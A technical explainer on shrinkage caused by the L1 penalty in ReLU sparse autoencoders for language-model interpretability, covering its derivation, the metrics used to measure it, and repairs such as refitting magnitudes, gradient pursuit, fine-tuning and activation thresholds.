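# Fixes for L1 shrinkage that keep the ReLU sparse autoencoder

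## How the L1 penalty makes active features too small

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list. Each learned direction is called a feature, and its weight in the sum is its activation. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, where the goal is to explain what a network computes in terms of parts that a person can understand.

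Single neurons are poor units for analyzing a network because many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. This works only if few features are active at once. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to recover those directions.

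Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty keeps most features at zero, but it also makes the active ones weaker than they should be, an error that researchers call shrinkage or feature suppression. Newer architectures (gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders) eventually replaced the original design, but several fixes for shrinkage keep most of it, and they all start from the same few lines of algebra.

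### The baseline autoencoder

The encoder takes an activation vector x of length d, subtracts a learned bias b₀, multiplies the result by a matrix E and adds a second bias b. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, then gives the vector of feature activations f. The decoder multiplies f by a matrix D and adds b₀ back:

f = ReLU(E(x − b₀) + b)

x̂ = Df + b₀

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and D normally has many more than d columns, where d is the number of entries in x. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

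Training minimises the average, over all those vectors, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the L1 penalty, and the coefficient λ sets how much error the training accepts for a given cut in activation. The quantity researchers would like to penalise is the number of active features, but that count gives gradient descent no slope to follow, since a small change in an activation almost never changes it. The sum of the activations does have a slope, and it reaches its minimum when every feature is off, so it stands in for the count.

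*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, explains why the columns of D must have length one. Without that constraint, training could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. A later recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lets the columns have any length but multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, which also prevents this. This change doesn't remove shrinkage, which the team listed among the things still to improve.

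### Shrinkage for a single feature

Take one feature whose true strength on some input is g. Suppose that its decoder direction is already correct and that no other feature interferes. The encoder outputs a number a, and the loss is

(a − g)² + λa

The slope of this expression in a is 2(a − g) + λ. At the correct answer, a = g, the slope is λ, which is positive, so the loss falls if the encoder outputs slightly less than the truth. A small shortfall δ adds only δ² to the squared error while it saves λδ in penalty, and for small enough δ the saving is always larger. Setting the slope to zero gives the best output:

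a = g − λ/2

When g is below λ/2 this would be negative. The ReLU rules that out, and the best output is zero.

The amount of shrinkage does not depend on how often the feature occurs. If the feature is present on a fraction p of inputs, p multiplies both the error and the penalty, so it drops out of the minimisation. The penalty lowers the activation by a constant λ/2, so weak activations shrink by a larger proportion than strong ones.

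Statisticians know this behaviour from the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients, where it is called soft thresholding. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes training a sparse autoencoder as an attempt to approximate the Lasso's solution in a single pass through the encoder. As a result, the autoencoder's activations are sparse, like the Lasso's coefficients, and the nonzero ones are biased toward zero in the same way.

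The size of the offset depends on how a paper writes its loss, which makes values of λ hard to compare. Chaudhry and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so their offset is λ where the formula above gives λ/2. Bricken and colleagues note that their error term is a mean over the elements of the vector while their penalty is a sum over features. Under that convention the offset also grows with d. Wright and Sharkey, whom Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit with raising awareness of shrinkage, likewise divided the squared error by d. With c for the penalty coefficient, the one-feature loss becomes (a − g)²/d + ca, and its minimum lies at

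a = g − cd/2

For c = 0.002 and d = 512, the offset is 0.512.

| True strength | Learned activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.488 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.488 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |

In this idealised case, the penalty preserves the order of the surviving features but changes their proportions. A feature that is five times as strong as another appears about nine times as strong (4.488 against 0.488).

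Real features overlap, and a real encoder must approximate the ideal output on every input with only one linear map and one bias per feature. The formula therefore gives the direction and rough pattern of the error, but does not predict the error for each feature. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a direct test of the direction, which holds fixed a trained autoencoder's decoder and its choice of active features on each input, then searches for the magnitudes that minimise reconstruction error. If the original magnitudes carried no bias, the search should move them up about as much as down.

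In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) ran this test on a toy network that compresses 32 synthetic features into 8 dimensions. The autoencoders had 128 features, with about four active per input. For the autoencoder with an L1 penalty, the search raised active magnitudes by 22.5% on average and cut squared error by 91.2%. For a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest encoder outputs and has no penalty, the same search changed the average magnitude by only −0.05% but still cut the error by 64.8%.

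That last number is a reason to interpret the 91.2% cautiously. Refitting can reduce a one-pass encoder's error even when the encoder shrinks nothing, so a fall in error is weak evidence of shrinkage. The consistent upward movement is better evidence, and it appeared only under the L1 penalty. This network is too small to show how large the movement would be in a language model.

Shrinkage matters to anyone who interprets the strength of a feature, for instance by setting an alarm to go off above a certain activation. It also matters to researchers who put reconstructions back into the language model. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that underestimated magnitudes can distort the whole reconstructed vector and so worsen the model's downstream performance.

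### Detecting a feature and estimating its size

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace the problem to the baseline encoder's use of one number per feature for two purposes. The feature counts as active if the number is above zero, and the number's size is the estimate of the feature's strength.

The L1 penalty is needed to detect which features are active, because without it training would do little to keep features at zero and the decomposition would stop being sparse. The penalty doesn't help estimate how strongly those features are active. Lowering an activation from 5 to 4.488, for example, makes the reconstruction worse without switching any feature off. The penalty affects both tasks because it applies to the encoder's output, which the baseline design uses both to detect features and to estimate their activations.

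The ReLU also ties detecting whether a feature is active to estimating how active it is. When the encoder uses a negative bias to zero out weak, spurious signals, that bias lowers every strong signal by the same amount.

The one-feature derivation assumed a correct decoder direction, but the penalty acts throughout training, while E and D are still being learned. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that it can therefore leave the autoencoder with worse directions as well as smaller magnitudes, and rescaling the magnitudes later will not correct the directions. If they are right, a repair applied after training can only partly undo the penalty's effects, even if it removes the shrinkage completely.

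### How researchers measure sparsity, fidelity and shrinkage

**L0** is the average number of features active on an input, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. In the baseline design, researchers choose λ, train the autoencoder, and then measure L0, because they can't set it directly.

**Loss recovered** measures how much of the language model's performance survives when reconstructions replace its activations. The underlying quantity is the model's cross-entropy loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Write L for the loss of the untouched model, L_SAE for its loss with reconstructions in place, and L_zero for its loss when zeros replace the activations. Then

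loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0.

This measure can make a mediocre reconstruction look excellent, because its zero point is the model's performance with the activations deleted, which can be extremely poor. Gao and colleagues built an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4 that scored 98.2%, yet with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

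Scores also don't compare well between different parts of one model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a loss of 2.5426 for Gemma-7B, an open language model from Google. Deleting the residual stream (the running total that carries information from layer to layer) at layer 20 raises the loss to 19.5891, while deleting only the output of that layer's MLP, one of its two main components, raises it to 2.6881. An autoencoder that adds 0.1 to the loss would therefore score about 99.4% on the residual stream and about 31% on the MLP output, even though the added loss is the same. Comparing scores within one site is safer. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that using the raw change in loss instead would relabel the axis of their plots without changing the comparisons.

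**The L2 ratio** is the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the input, averaged over inputs. Shrunken activations shorten the reconstruction, so a ratio below 1 can indicate shrinkage. But an autoencoder that misses part of the input altogether will usually also return a shorter vector, even if it estimates the rest correctly.

**The relative reconstruction bias**, written γ, corrects for this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define it through the single factor, 1/γ, by which one should multiply all reconstructions to make the squared error as small as possible. If the best factor is 1, the reconstructions have no overall bias in scale. If stretching them would help, γ is below 1. Solving for γ gives

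γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E[·] here denotes an average over inputs and x̂ · x is the dot product of reconstruction and input.

An example shows how γ and the L2 ratio can differ. Suppose every input has squared length 100 and every reconstruction has squared length 80, with a squared error of 20. The dot product is then (80 + 100 − 20)/2 = 80, so γ is exactly 1. The L2 ratio is √0.8, or about 0.89, which might look like shrinkage of a tenth. Actually shrinking each reconstruction by a tenth lowers γ to 0.9 and the L2 ratio to 0.80, but raises the squared error only from 20 to 20.8. When most of the error comes from what the autoencoder fails to represent, removing a uniform shrinkage of this size reduces the error very little.

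Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was below 1 for baseline autoencoders on the activations of a one-layer language model, and that it fell further as λ rose. This matches the derivation, in which the offset is proportional to λ. Because γ is a single factor for the whole autoencoder, it can't show that weak features lose a larger share than strong ones.

Sparsity trades off against fidelity, so a single pair of scores is hard to judge. In one set of runs that Anthropic reported on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced L0 from about 82 to 9, but it also reduced loss recovered from 0.957 to 0.839. Researchers therefore train a series of autoencoders at different values of λ and compare whole curves of fidelity against sparsity. A method is a **Pareto improvement** if it reconstructs better at every sparsity level compared, or equally well with fewer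 active features.

Even a clear win on those curves doesn't show that an autoencoder's features are interpretable. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per input could reconstruct perfectly, by storing a separate direction for every possible input, but would explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 sparse autoencoders, call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder. They warn that it can hide uninterpretable high-frequency features, which are active on a large share of tokens, for example more than one in ten. L0 can't reveal these features because it is an average, so it can be the same whether a few features fire almost constantly and many fire rarely, or activity is spread more evenly. Measuring the fraction of tokens on which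 each feature is active does reveal them.

### Where a repair can act

The simplest fix is to refit the magnitudes of a trained autoencoder's features with the penalty switched off, keeping the same features active, as Wright and Sharkey did. Raising the activation thresholds of a trained autoencoder instead changes which features are active, by removing weak activations that the L1 penalty left in place. Other fixes change training. One replaces L1 with a concave penalty, such as a tanh or a square root, whose slope falls as an activation grows, so that strong features are shrunk less. ProLU keeps a sparsity penalty but changes the activation function, so that a feature can have a threshold without having it subtracted from its magnitude.

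## Refitting feature magnitudes after training

The least invasive fix for shrinkage keeps the original training unchanged and corrects the feature magnitudes afterwards. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, gave each feature of a trained autoencoder its own multiplier and fitted the multipliers without the L1 penalty. This recovered part of the lost accuracy without activating any additional features. In later tests, shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the gap between baseline autoencoders and newer designs.

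### One multiplier per feature

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train a baseline autoencoder in the usual way, with the L1 penalty.
2. Insert a multiplier sᵢ for each feature i between the encoder and the decoder.
3. Freeze the encoder.
4. Train the multipliers, and optionally the decoder, on squared reconstruction error alone.

The reconstruction becomes

x̂ = D(s ⊙ f) + b_d

where s ⊙ f is the vector of activations with each one multiplied by its own factor, and b_d is the decoder's bias. In this version of the autoencoder the encoder does not subtract b_d from the input, so training b_d has no effect on which features are active.

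Freezing the encoder preserves sparsity. A positive multiplier keeps zero activations at zero and positive activations positive, so each feature stays active on exactly the same inputs and L0 cannot change.

Wright and Sharkey tested this on Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers. They trained one autoencoder with 2,048 features on the residual stream after each layer, where the activation vectors have 512 entries. Each autoencoder trained for six passes through 100 million tokens of web text, with a penalty coefficient of 0.002. The autoencoders' L0 ranged from about 13 to 81.

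They then fine-tuned each autoencoder on the same 100 million tokens in six different ways, which differ in what they train besides the multipliers. As a control, they also continued the original training, penalty included, for the same number of tokens. The table gives averages over the six layers. The perplexity gap is the rise in the language model's perplexity when reconstructions replace its activations. (Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so a value of 38 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 38 tokens.)

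| Method | Trained besides the multipliers | L0 | Cut in squared error | Cut in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Nothing | Unchanged | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Unrotated Decoder | Decoder bias | Unchanged | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Decoder | Decoder bias and directions | Unchanged | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Unrotated Encoder | Encoder biases | Rose sharply | – | – |
| Encoder | Encoder biases and matrix | Rose sharply | – | – |
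| Unrotated All | Encoder and decoder biases | Rose sharply | – | – |
| Control | (No multipliers; original training continued) | – | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Extra training alone barely helped in the control, so the gains came from removing the penalty and refitting. The refit also takes little compute, since all the methods except Encoder converged within 20 to 30 million tokens, at most a twentieth of the 600 million used in the original training.

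Training any part of the encoder ruined sparsity, even when only the encoder biases, one per feature, were trained. The one-feature derivation suggests why. The penalty lowers an active feature's output by a constant, and the direct way to restore it is to raise that feature's encoder bias by the same constant. But the bias also determines when the ReLU outputs zero. Raising it by 0.5 to correct the feature where it was already active also activates the feature wherever its pre-ReLU value was between −0.5 and 0. The penalty discouraged such weak activations during the original training, but without it, training favors any activation that reduces the error even slightly.

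### What the refit recovered

Before fine-tuning, reconstructions in every layer but the last were on average less than 90% as long as their inputs. The next table shows how the Decoder method changed each layer's autoencoder.

| Layer | L0 | L2 ratio before | L2 ratio after | Cut in squared error | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 3% | 93.8 | 78.8 |
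| 2 | 16.8 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 5% | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| 3 | 45.5 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 12% | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 10% | 85.1 | 75.7 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 10% | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| 6 | 80.7 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 12% | 73.2 | 61.3 |

The unmodified model's perplexity on this text was about 38, and even the repaired autoencoders raised it considerably. With the layer 5 autoencoder in place, for example, the repair lowered perplexity from 67.6 to 61.8, about a fifth of the way to 38.

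The L2 ratios in layers 1 to 5 rose but did not reach 1. Wright and Sharkey suggest that the remaining shortfall comes from features missing from the encoder and from other errors that the decoder cannot correct. Multiplying all the multipliers and the decoder bias by one constant scales every reconstruction by that constant. Once the Decoder method has converged, no such scaling can reduce the squared error much further, so the relative reconstruction bias γ must be close to 1 on the training data. This supports Wright and Sharkey's explanation, because it rules out uniform shrinkage as the cause of the shortfall.

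Layer 6 is harder to explain. Its L2 ratio was already 0.995, yet fine-tuning cut its squared error by 12%, as much as in any other layer. Either much of that gain came from something other than longer reconstructions, or there was shrinkage that the ratio didn't reflect. The ratio is an average over inputs, so reconstructions that are too long on some inputs can offset reconstructions that are too short on others.

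The refit also reduced the perplexity gap by a larger share than the squared error. Part of this difference arises because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, which exaggerates improvements at the high end. In layer 5, the Decoder method closed about 19% of the gap in perplexity and about 15% of the gap in cross-entropy loss, while cutting squared error by 10%. The remaining difference could mean that understated features disturb the language model out of proportion to their share of the squared error.

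Researchers disagree about whether a model is unusually sensitive to its autoencoder's errors. According to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gurnee found that these errors raise the loss more than random perturbations of the same size, but follow-up work by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim found that the effect disappears with a different kind of random perturbation.

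Between the Scale and Decoder rows, the improvement grew from 6% to 9% in squared error and from 16% to 24% in the perplexity gap. Nearly all of this increase came from letting the decoder directions change, since training the decoder bias alongside the multipliers added almost nothing. Changes in direction therefore account for about a third of the total benefit, although the refit was meant to correct magnitudes. The directions moved only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 between a feature's direction before and after, which corresponds to a turn of about 11 degrees. Weak or frequent features turned more than others.

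The Scale method is the safer choice for someone who has already labelled an autoencoder's features. It doesn't change which inputs activate a feature or the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction, so Wright and Sharkey argue that in theory it should not affect interpretability.

### Strength and frequency

The size of each fitted multiplier allows a test of the theory. The one-feature derivation puts the loss at cd/2, which is 0.512 in this experiment, so restoring a feature of true strength g takes a multiplier of

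s = g / (g − cd/2)

A feature of strength 5 then needs a multiplier of 1.11, while a feature of strength 1 needs 2.05. The multiplier should fall as strength rises and should not depend on how often the feature occurs.

Wright and Sharkey checked both predictions in layer 5, using the Decoder method and leaving out features that almost never fired. They report similar results in the other layers. Multipliers fell with strength, as predicted, with a correlation of −0.71 between a feature's multiplier and the logarithm of its average activation. But multipliers also rose with frequency, with a correlation of 0.79 where the theory predicts none. Because strength and frequency are not independent, the researchers recalculated each correlation with the other variable held fixed. Both correlations remained but were weaker, at −0.50 for strength and 0.65 for frequency.

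They then looked at the amount added to each feature's average activation instead of the multiplier. The theory predicts that this amount is the same for every feature. Strength had almost no correlation with it (−0.08), as predicted, but the correlation rose to 0.38 with frequency held fixed. Frequency again had a clear positive correlation, 0.57 on its own and 0.65 with strength held fixed. The data therefore support the prediction that weak features lose a larger share of their activation, but the claim that every feature loses the same amount is at best a rough approximation.

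A single multiplier is also the wrong shape for the error it is meant to correct. Suppose that a feature has a true strength of 5 on half of the inputs where it occurs and 1 on the other half. The penalised encoder outputs 4.488 and 0.488. The multiplier that minimises squared error is

s = (5 × 4.488 + 1 × 0.488) / (4.488² + 0.488²) ≈ 1.125

which turns the two outputs into 5.05 and 0.55. The strong activation is now slightly too high and the weak one is still barely half of what it should be, because the large error on strong activations dominates the fit. A commenter on the post asked why the method did not simply add the missing constant back. In this example, adding 0.512 whenever the feature is active would restore both values exactly.

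### Regression dilution

Frequency ought to matter because of regression dilution, which is unrelated to the penalty. Regression dilution is the tendency of a fitted coefficient to come out too small when the input variable is noisy. An autoencoder's encoder is noisy because when a feature is absent, other features with partly overlapping directions can still produce some activation for it. Wright and Sharkey point out that the rarer a feature is, the more of its activation comes from this interference.

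A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let the feature have strength g on a fraction p of inputs and be absent on the rest. Let the encoder's output be the true value plus independent noise that averages zero and has mean square v. The multiplier that minimises squared error is then

m = pg² / (pg² + v)

With g = 2 and v = 0.01, a feature present on 10% of inputs gets a multiplier of 0.98. At 1% the multiplier drops to 0.80, and at 0.1% to 0.29. Even without a sparsity penalty, minimising squared error makes the rare feature too weak, because a larger multiplier would also amplify the noise on the many inputs where the feature is absent.

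Refitting cannot correct this dilution, because it minimises the same squared error with the same noisy encoder output and so reaches the same value. Only an encoder that separates the feature from its neighbours more cleanly would correct it, and refitting has to keep the encoder frozen.

Regression dilution does not explain the frequency result either. It weakens rare features, but the refit does not correct this, so Wright and Sharkey still expected no relation between frequency and the fitted multipliers. Instead, the multipliers were largest for frequent features. One possible reason is that their prediction assumes features interfere with each other only slightly. Features active on a large share of tokens have many more chances to overlap with others, so the one-feature formula should be least reliable for them. The experiment does not test this explanation.

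### The same repair in regression

Selecting variables with a penalty and then refitting them without it is an old idea in statistics. Post-lasso refitting keeps only the variables that the Lasso selected and re-estimates their coefficients by ordinary least squares. In a sparse autoencoder, the explanatory variables for a single input x are the columns of the decoder D, and their coefficients are the feature activations.

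Wright and Sharkey cite work by Belloni and Chernozhukov as a precedent. In *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (2010), Belloni and Chernozhukov proved that as data accumulate, the refitted estimate approaches the truth at least as fast as the Lasso estimate, with a smaller bias. This holds even if the Lasso misses some relevant variables, roughly because those have small coefficients. If the Lasso selects all the relevant variables and few others, the refitted estimate can converge strictly faster.

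In their simulations, with 500 candidate variables of which 5 mattered, refitting clearly beat the Lasso at intermediate signal strengths and made little difference when the signal was very weak. When the Lasso had selected too many variables, dropping the smallest coefficients before refitting worked even better.

The relaxed lasso, which Meinshausen proposed in 2007, allows a partial correction. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) gives a simplified form,

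β_relaxed = φ β_lasso + (1 − φ) β_refit

where β_lasso holds the Lasso's coefficients, β_refit holds the refitted ones, and φ lies between 0 and 1. Setting φ = 1 returns the Lasso and φ = 0 the full refit. For a coefficient that the Lasso has shrunk from 5 to 4.488, φ = 0.5 would give 4.744. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) likewise describes the method as undoing the Lasso's shrinkage to an adjustable degree.

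A partial correction may be better than a full one, because a full refit removes the shrinkage from variables that the Lasso selected by mistake as well as from the relevant ones. *On Lasso refitting strategies* (2017) cites a result by Lederer that blind least-squares refitting is not always advisable. Statisticians are still working on partial corrections. *Generalized Ridge Refitting for the Lasso and Prediction Improvement Bounds* (2026) shows that the relaxed lasso is a special case of refitting with a quadratic penalty, as long as the selected variables and the signs of their coefficients stay the same.

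The analogy with autoencoders is limited because the Lasso cannot alter a regression's explanatory variables, which are data, whereas an autoencoder learns its decoder directions while the penalty is on. Refitting the coefficients leaves those directions unchanged. Wright and Sharkey's multipliers are also much coarser than post-lasso, because each feature gets one correction for all inputs, while post-lasso would choose new coefficients for each input.

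### The best possible magnitudes

Gao and colleagues proposed a test for shrinkage that makes this finer correction by searching for the best magnitudes on each input separately. They ran it on language-model autoencoders. They name the relaxed lasso and k-SVD, a classical algorithm for learning a dictionary of directions, among its precedents.

The search raised activations on average in ReLU autoencoders, while in TopK autoencoders it made smaller changes, about equally up and down. Reconstruction error and the language model's loss improved noticeably in both, but refinement closed only part of the gap between the two designs.

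No rule for correcting magnitudes can reach a lower squared error than that search does with the same decoder and the same active features, because the search can choose a different magnitude for every feature on every input. Wright and Sharkey's Scale method is far more constrained, since it uses only one number per feature. If a ReLU autoencoder with the best possible magnitudes still does worse than a TopK autoencoder, the remaining difference must come from which features are active or from the directions that the decoder has learned.

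### Rescale and shift

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a similar test against their gated autoencoder, which uses separate calculations to decide whether a feature is active and how strong it is. They wanted to know whether the gated design performed better only because it had no shrinkage. So they took baseline autoencoders trained on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model, froze all the weights, and added two learned numbers per feature: a factor r and a shift t. With z for the frozen encoder's output before the ReLU, the activation becomes

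f = ReLU(rz + t) if z > 0, and f = 0 otherwise

With the condition on z, a feature can be active only where it was active before refitting. The shift can therefore add back a constant without switching on other features, which Wright and Sharkey's multipliers cannot do. In the one-feature derivation, setting r to 1 and t to the lost amount would correct the shrinkage perfectly.

The modification removed the shrinkage but improved loss recovered only a little. A large gap remained between the corrected baseline and a gated autoencoder with the same number of features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that most of the gated design's advantage comes from better encoder and decoder directions.

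The test supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because it rules out magnitudes as the main cause without separating directions from thresholds. Freezing the baseline's weights fixed both its directions and the thresholds at which its features become active. A gated autoencoder learns its own thresholds, so it could be ahead because it is better at leaving out weak, spurious activations. The researchers raise this possibility elsewhere in the paper, where they suggest that pruning a baseline autoencoder's many weak activations might close some of the gap.

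### Inference-time optimisation

One way to judge the decoder directions separately is to discard the encoder. A trained decoder is a list of directions, and an algorithm can search that list for a good sparse combination each time a new input arrives. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls this inference-time optimisation. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) describes a version based on an existing algorithm, gradient pursuit, which builds up the combination one feature at a time:

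1. Subtract the current reconstruction from the input. The difference is the residual.
2. Find the decoder direction with the largest dot product with the residual, and add that feature to the active set.
3. Adjust the magnitudes of all the features in the set with one gradient step, using the step size that reduces the squared error most.
4. Reset any negative magnitude to zero.
5. Repeat until the number of steps equals the desired L0.

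The step size has an exact formula. If v is the gradient direction for the magnitudes and r the residual, a step of size η changes the reconstruction by ηDv, and the error is smallest at

η = (Dv · r) / (Dv · Dv)

Refitting changes only the magnitudes of features the encoder has already selected. Gradient pursuit also selects the features, and each choice can depend on those already selected. A ReLU encoder computes every feature's output separately in one pass, so its selection of one feature can't depend on the others it selects.

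On a one-layer model, replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit generally gave much better loss recovered at the same sparsity. Gradient pursuit performed very poorly with a random set of directions, so the learned decoder was contributing a great deal. Replying to a comment on the post, a team member said they had also tried two narrower fixes: applying a learned scale after training, and keeping the encoder's top features while optimising their magnitudes for each input. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, which he took as evidence that it selects better features as well as better magnitudes. He gave no figures, but the result is consistent with the ceiling in Gao and colleagues' test.

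The team then held the algorithm fixed and compared decoders. The best decoder came from an autoencoder trained to an L0 of about 99. It beat the decoders of sparser autoencoders even when gradient pursuit was limited to far fewer features, such as 20 per input. The sparser autoencoders were trained with larger L1 penalties, so this is fairly direct evidence that a strong penalty produces worse directions.

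Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the same method to compare baseline and gated decoders. Gated decoders had what they call a small but real advantage at most sparsity levels. However, the best baseline decoder, again from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, performed about as well as the best gated decoder, whose autoencoder had an L0 of about 20. They caution that L0 may exaggerate the contrast, because baseline autoencoders tend to have many features with very low activations, which count towards L0 but contribute little.

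The gated autoencoder's encoder fell short of gradient pursuit by much less than the baseline's did, and the baseline's gap remained larger even after the rescale and shift had removed shrinkage. Since the best decoders were nearly equal, the baseline's main weakness at a given sparsity appears to be its encoder, specifically how it selects features.

Gradient pursuit is not a straightforward replacement for the encoder. For one feature the team examined, the two methods agreed closely on strong activations, but their weak activations were barely correlated, and nobody knows which method better matches what the language model represents. Bricken and colleagues had argued that a language model could hardly use features that only an iterative search can find, since the model cannot run such a search. The team inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious loss of interpretability, but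 recommended a more detailed study before anyone replaced encoders with gradient pursuit.

### Short fine-tunes of the whole autoencoder

More recent work on post-training repair has dropped the restriction to magnitudes. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, fine-tuned the entire autoencoder, encoder included, for the last 25 million tokens of training, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. During this stage the loss measures what the reconstruction does to the language model as well as how close it is to the original vector:

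loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ with and without the reconstruction. Braun and colleagues had earlier used such a combined loss for the whole of training, an approach known as end-to-end training. This takes a lot of compute because each step runs the language model twice and passes gradients back through it.

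The squared error and the KL divergence differ in scale by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and the layer. Karvonen therefore resets the coefficient α on every batch to the squared error divided by the KL divergence, which makes the two terms equal in size and keeps the total at the level of the original squared error. A sparsity penalty tuned for the earlier stage then keeps roughly the right weight in this one.

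For ReLU autoencoders, Karvonen does nearly the opposite of Wright and Sharkey, who froze the encoder so that they could remove the penalty. Karvonen trains the encoder and so has to keep the penalty, automatically raising it slightly when L0 drifts too high and lowering it slightly when L0 drifts too low. The penalty therefore still pushes activations to shrink during the fine-tune.

The fine-tune reduced the added cross-entropy loss by 20% to 50% across autoencoders for two open language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at most sparsity levels in about half the time. The exception was a TopK autoencoder with only 20 active features per input, for which 25 million tokens did not appear to be enough.

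Karvonen then tried smaller corrections to find the source of the improvement. One froze the autoencoder and passed its reconstruction through a small added linear layer, which achieved about 60% of the gain. Another restricted the changes in the autoencoder's own weight matrices to rank 2, so each change combined only two patterns, and still achieved more than half of the gain. Adding the linear layer to a fully fine-tuned autoencoder brought almost no further improvement. Karvonen infers that these methods all remove the same simple error, which training on squared error leaves behind.

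At least part of that error must come from something other than shrinkage, because Karvonen made these comparisons on a TopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty to shrink its activations. A more likely cause is the squared error, which weights every direction in the activation vector equally even though some directions matter much more to the model's predictions. This also makes Karvonen's improvement in cross-entropy hard to compare with that of Wright and Sharkey, who never trained on the language model's predictions.

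Shrinkage may still explain why fine-tuning affected the SAEBench results of ReLU and TopK autoencoders differently. After 15 million tokens of fine-tuning, ReLU autoencoders improved substantially on sparse probing, which tests whether single features match known concepts, and on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, while leaving related facts alone. They got worse at spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting features can remove a bias from a classifier. TopK autoencoders changed less, improving on spurious correlation removal and getting worse on RAVEL.

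Karvonen offers two hypotheses for the contrast. ReLU autoencoders may have had more to gain because their reconstructions started out worse, or shrinkage may have led them to learn less faithful features. The benchmark results cannot distinguish between these hypotheses, but they do show that a large improvement in fidelity after training can make an autoencoder worse at some of the tasks researchers want it for.

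## Raising activation thresholds after training

Thresholding after training keeps the autoencoder's weights and sets any activation below a chosen level to zero. It changes which features are active, whereas refitting changes only the magnitudes of active features. Thresholding lowers L0 with some loss of accuracy and does not correct shrinkage by itself. It helps indirectly, because a researcher who can restore sparsity afterwards can train with a weaker L1 penalty, which shrinks activations less.

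### Cutting off versus lowering the bias

With z for a feature's encoder output before the ReLU and θ for the cut-off, the activation becomes

f = z if z > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Setting θ to zero gives back the ReLU. (JumpReLU autoencoders use the same function but learn θ during training.)

Lowering every encoder bias by θ would switch off exactly the same features, but it would also subtract θ from all the features that stay on. For θ = 0.1:

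| Encoder output | Plain ReLU | Cut-off at 0.1 | Bias lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 |

Unlike a cut-off, lowering the bias adds to the shrinkage that the L1 penalty has already caused. A commenter made this point about *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* (2024), a blog post that tested such cut-offs alongside a square-root penalty used in training, and the post was revised accordingly.

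### Do weak activations mean anything?

The case for a cut-off began with inspecting features. The post describes a feature in layer 3 of Pythia-70M that activates mostly on apostrophes. Some of the tokens that activate it weakly are conceptually similar, but a great many are not. Similarly, if 20 features are active on one input, the strongest five or so make a decent amount of sense, and the other 15 make less sense the weaker they are.

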